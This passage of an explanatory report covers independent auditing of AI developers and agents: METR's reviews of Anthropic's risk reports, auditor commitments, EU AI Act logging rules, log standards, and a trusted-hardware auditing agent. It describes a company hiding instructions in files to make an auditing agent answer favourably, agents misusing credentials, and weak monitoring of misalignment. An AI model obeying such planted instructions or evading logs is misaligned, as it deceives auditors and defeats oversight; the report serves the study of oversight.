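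METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

#### The October review

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

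METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

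The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from the published report alone.

The reviewers' evidence still came from a document that Anthropic had written. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a company's account of itself is weak evidence, however independent its readers are. The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review ranks near the bottom of all three scales, because the company's own model is assessing the company's argument about its models.

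#### New terms of access

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. When METR later applied it in work with Anthropic, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any of its findings depended significantly on that material. Readers would then at least know when important evidence was missing.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for independence include that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains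 that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, but it kept the right to require some redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

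The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

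#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for accountants. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has.

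Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Without the veto, Anthropic has a harder time suppressing an unwelcome conclusion, and METR's published disagreements are evidence that it is willing to reach one. But the new terms do not remove the social ties, and METR still works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but the comparison is weak because bank supervisors have legal powers. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, METR would need enforceable rights of access to reach the top grade for control.

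Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating Anthropic's models.

### The commitment to hire outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

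The deadlines add dates to an accord that the companies signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The published list of commitments does not mention agent logs, transcripts or other records the auditors may examine, so it is unclear whether they will be able to investigate what a company's agents did or only review its policies and test results. Companies may also meet the commitment in different ways. Anthropic describes its September pledge as working with "auditors or evaluators", which could include an organisation that tests models and never looks at past actions.

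An auditor that a company chooses and pays can get at most grade 2 for control. Its other two grades would depend on which AI tools it uses and whether it can get records that the company could not have rewritten. A contract could settle both points, for instance by giving the auditor regular checkpoints of the agents' logs and requiring it to disclose which models it uses. Auditors may or may not have a legal right to those records.

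The auditors will also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. The science of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control is still very young. Claims about past actions are easier to check. An auditor hired in December could start by testing a claim such as "no agent used credentials outside its permissions in November", if the company kept the necessary records.

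## What records must be kept, and who may see them?

An auditor hired after an agent has acted depends on the records the company chose or was required to keep. The AI Act will soon set minimum record-keeping requirements for some agents in the EU.

### The EU's rules on logs and oversight

Four articles of the Act matter most for auditors, and all four apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". The provider is the agent's developer, the company that develops the whole system and sells it or uses it under its own name. It may not be the company that serves the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually the operator.

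| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
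| 26 | Operator | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs from high-risk systems to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act prescribes no format or specific fields for all other high-risk systems.

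IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams rely on an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what they had authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Zhao notes that even a log of the reviewer's confirmations would not show that they understood the system's limitations or were aware of automation bias.

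### When is an agent high-risk?

Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. One route into the category is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The other is Annex I, which covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

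The document agent in the email case would probably not be high-risk if it only summarised papers and sent emails, but it probably would be if the firm used it to rank job applicants. Some systems with an Annex III use are exempt because they pose no significant risk. Their developers must document this assessment of the risk before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 because the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use. Systems that fall under Annex I have until 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, none of the four articles obliges anyone to log an agent's actions.

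The regulation also adds "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes. The codes describe which systems an assessment body is competent to assess, and they do not make agents high-risk.

Some agents may be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without the logging duties. Agents often get new models and tools, so whether they stay exempt will largely depend on which of these changes count as significant.

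### Why a lawful log may not settle a claim

Suppose a company uses a recruitment agent in 2028 and claims that a recruiter approved every rejection letter. For each letter, the agent's harness automatically logs the time, the agent's version, the name of the email tool, the status "success" and the words "confirmed by user". The company uses the log to monitor the agent and keeps it for six months.

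This log might well satisfy Article 12, but an auditor could not use it to support the claim, so the verdict would be undecidable. The harness wrote the confirmation itself. The log contains neither the recipient nor a hash of the letter, so the auditor cannot tell which letter the recruiter approved. No independent record shows whether the agent sent letters that the log omits.

The company could make the claim checkable by having its authorization server record each approval with the recipient and the letter's hash, then comparing those approvals with its mail gateway's delivery records. Article 12 doesn't specifically require either record. Zhao rejects the argument that complying with Article 12 is enough, because the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

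### Standards and drafts

Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. The documents below are all non-binding drafts. Zhao gives the status of the first three as of September 2026.

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging by AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Under approval | Logging, as the first part of a European framework for trustworthy AI |
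| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft, July 2026 | Public documentation of AI datasets and models |
| Agent Audit Trail | Internet-Draft, August 2026, which expires on 19 February 2027 | A log format for AI agents |

If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act, authorities will presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

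NIST AI 300-1, from the US standards agency, provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public and leaves whole systems to future work. It has no defined field for an approval gate or for the policy that determines whether a tool call goes ahead. An operator could complete the template for its model without documenting the controls that an auditor of the agent would ask about.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the only one of the four written specifically for agents. It proposes a hash-chained log in which every entry identifies the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and has a single author, who works at a security company.

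The format's most useful field for auditors shows whether the software wrote an entry before, during or after the action. If a gate blocks a call, an entry written beforehand is evidence that the gate decided in time. For a high-risk system, the format requires an entry before any action that changes an outside system, such as sending a message, and another should follow with the result. The software could label a late entry as an early one, so an outside timestamp would be better evidence. An auditor could compare that timestamp with the time the mail gateway delivered the message.

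Sharif allows an agent with weak or no identity checks to write its own log, but the agent must not hide that it did so. If an outside authority has certified the agent's identity, Sharif recommends but does not require that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with its own key. The operator may still control the gateway.

Operators should not rely on the draft's account of the law. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them. It also states that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the lifecycle of AI systems and prEN 18229-1 as one for transparency, but both titles refer to logging.

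### The Singapore Consensus

In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten legally non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents. The third, auditability, means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

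The report divides the work of auditability among three groups:

- **Agent developers** build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Developers also build an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their use, protect the logs, make tampering detectable, and set up alerts.
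- **Whoever runs the orchestration layer**, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

This division helps identify who is at fault when a log is inadequate. The developer is at fault if the software could not record a recipient, and the operator is at fault if it switched that field off. The third duty is harder to assign when no single company coordinates the agents.

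The division makes the deployer, often the party under audit, responsible for protecting the log. It does not require anyone else to hold a checkpoint or write a second record. Bengio and colleagues also see regulators converging on automatic logs in which tampering is detectable. Article 12 requires automatic logs but does not mention detecting tampering.

### Who may read the logs?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law, can also request documentation through the market surveillance authority. In the recruitment example, such a body could use this route to investigate whether the agent treated applicants unfairly.

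The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over some agents. With certain exceptions, it supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. Under the July regulation, it can order a company to provide access to such a system, explain it, and keep any data needed to assess compliance. It can also inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors. An audit with these powers would come close to Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade for control. National authorities would normally still supervise an agent that a firm built on another company's model.

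None of the four articles gives the operator's client the right to read a log. A client who wants an independent audit has to negotiate access, as METR did with Anthropic. The contract should list the specific records, since a right to "the agent's logs" might not include logs from the authorization server or the mail gateway.

### When evidence expires

Records can disappear before an auditor asks for them. Suppose the firm in the email case deletes its agent's logs after six months, and its model provider deletes requests and replies after 30 days. The provider would have deleted its copy of the request that led to the 6 March email by 5 April, and the firm would have deleted its own copy by 6 September. An auditor who started in October might still get the email from its recipient, but could not find out what the model had read before proposing it.

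Some customers ask for zero retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of requests and replies after answering. This protects confidential documents from a leak at the provider. But it also removes the kind of copy that Dai and colleagues used to check their own record of model calls. If the customer later altered its log, the auditor would have no provider's copy to compare it with.

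The Act's six-month minimum only partly solves this problem. It covers logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent the developer or operator controls them. The grant log and the mail gateway's log may be the most important evidence, but the minimum may not apply to them because they come from other systems. A company that only supplies the model may also have no duty to keep anything under Article 19, which applies to the developer of the high-risk system.

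Six months is also short compared with the five years the AI Office has to impose a fine after an infringement ends. An operator could therefore lawfully delete a log more than four years before the Office loses its power to impose a fine. The Office can order a company to retain data, but the order cannot restore data the company has already deleted. Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk agents for at least 12 months to allow for audits and investigations.

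An operator can reduce the risk by suspending deletion as soon as a complaint arrives and asking its provider and outside services to do the same. It has to agree on longer retention beforehand to cover complaints that arrive late. A provider with a zero-retention policy could still sign a hash of each request and reply before deleting them, which would let an auditor check the operator's copy.

### The case for and against full records

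An auditor would usually prefer a complete record, because nobody can predict every question an investigator will ask. A detail that seemed minor, such as the full text of a database command, may prove decisive. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents' written reasoning helped explain why they had acted.

But full records also create risks. A complete log of the document agent would contain clients' papers, employees' messages and perhaps the personal details of people who have never heard of the firm. It might also reveal the developer's prompts and safety filter rules. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive tool parameters. Hugging Face's log of the attack, for example, contained stolen credentials.

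Data protection law still applies to records kept under the AI Act, and it can override the six-month minimum. A person may also have a right to have their data erased, but deleting or changing an entry in a hash chain normally looks like tampering. In Sharif's format, the operator replaces the entry with a marker called a tombstone, which gives the reason for the deletion and keeps the original entry's number, time and hash, so that the next entry can still be checked against that hash.

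A tombstone shows an auditor that an entry once existed, but not whether the reason for deleting it was genuine. An operator could use a false erasure request to remove an embarrassing entry. The auditor would have to check the request or find the missing facts in another party's log.

### Keeping less, or showing less

Several methods let an operator disclose less without preventing an audit. The simplest is to decide what the audit must establish and keep only the fields needed for that. Zhao recommends this for the independent record, along with limits on access and retention. To check policy P-7, an auditor needs the recipient, the attachment's hash, the time and the grant, but not the text of the email. But nobody can later use this record to find out whether the text disclosed a client's identity.

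Another method is to store hashes. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and replaces the arguments of tool calls with a hash. This log records more than the IETF's identity draft requires, since the draft's minimum fields omit the arguments altogether. The operator still has to keep the originals elsewhere, under stricter access rules, and produce them when an auditor needs them.

Hashes also give little protection to short or predictable information. If a log contained a plain hash of the recipient's address, someone with a list of likely addresses could hash each one until they found a match. The same applies to names and account numbers. Sharif accepts that entries may contain personal data even in hashed form.

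An operator can instead keep the full content but encrypt it so that only a chosen reader can open it. Sello encrypts its receipts this way, and Agent Flight Recorder can do the same for logged events. If only the operator has the key, a client still depends on the operator's cooperation. Giving an outside auditor the key too protects the client better, but a thief could then steal it from either of them.

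### An auditor that reads but does not tell

In the most ambitious approach, nobody outside the company sees the data. A program reads it inside a trusted execution environment and reports only its conclusions. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system of this kind, published in April by a researcher at ARIA, a UK government research agency. An outside party asks questions about a company's private files, and an auditing agent based on a language model reads the files and answers them. An audit goes as follows:

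1. The company computes a hash of every file and signs the list. It also limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the agent may access the files for each question.
2. The auditing agent starts in a trusted execution environment. Its code is public, and the hardware signs a report showing which code is running, which both sides can check.
3. The outside party's software breaks a broad question into simple ones, each of which has a yes-or-no answer.
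4. The agent lists, searches and reads the files through the Model Context Protocol. It compares the hash of each file it reads with the company's list and stops if they differ. Both sides sign a hash chain of everything they exchange.
5. The agent answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and signs the answer. A filter blocks any other output.
6. The agent writes a detailed report of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the company can read it. The company could disclose it later, for instance in court.

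The limit on questions prevents the outside party from extracting the files one answer at a time. A choice between four answers reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to recover a 256-bit encryption key in one session. But repeated sessions could reveal more, and a single answer can reveal a sensitive fact, such as whether the files mention a particular client.

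#### What the tests showed

Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. For each paper, the system answered five questions. Two were about the paper: whether the code implemented what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. With the correct paper, 37 of the 42 answers to these two questions were "yes". The other five were "partial" or "no" and seemed right when a person inspected them. When the system received a randomly chosen wrong paper instead, all 42 answers were "no". An audit with the correct paper took between 20 and 85 minutes.

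The other three questions were about whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. These answers should not depend on which paper the system received, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed when the paper did. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is true only if the total includes the two questions about the paper. An auditor should therefore repeat questions that call for judgment before relying on the answers.

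As a further check, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the code and the system's answers. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers, none of them about whether the paper matched the code. In one case, the auditing agent had judged a project complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. Nobody checked all the answers by hand, and the agreement on the other 94 is only moderate evidence that they were right, because both systems used Google's models and could make the same mistakes.

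#### What the parties have to trust

The prototype did not provide the design's intended privacy. The test computer lacked the necessary hardware, so Rowstron simulated the trusted execution environment and its signed reports in software. The auditing agent also sent material from the files to a Gemini model on Google's servers. A smaller model inside the protected hardware would avoid this but would probably judge the files less well. Rowstron expects that providers will eventually offer their strongest models on protected hardware.

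A dishonest company could also hide instructions in its files that tell the auditing agent to give a favourable answer. The design cannot prevent this, but it ensures that any file with such an instruction is in the signed record, where a court could later find it. However, the detailed record is encrypted so that only the company can read it, and the outside party might therefore never have grounds to go to court. The outside party can ask the agent whether the files contain hidden instructions, though an agent that has already followed one may not answer correctly.

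The company also chooses which files to include. Hashing the list prevents changes during the audit, but a company that removed an incriminating log beforehand would pass every check. An outside party would need another record, such as a witnessed checkpoint of the log, to establish that the files were complete.

Rowstron expects the approach to work for other kinds of data but tested it only on code. In the email case, a client could use it to ask whether any attachment sent in March identified another client, without reading the attachments. An ordinary program in the same protected hardware would be more reliable than a language model for checking that every email had a grant. Because the agent's answers are restricted, it could answer only "unsure" if a log were missing and could not name the missing record.
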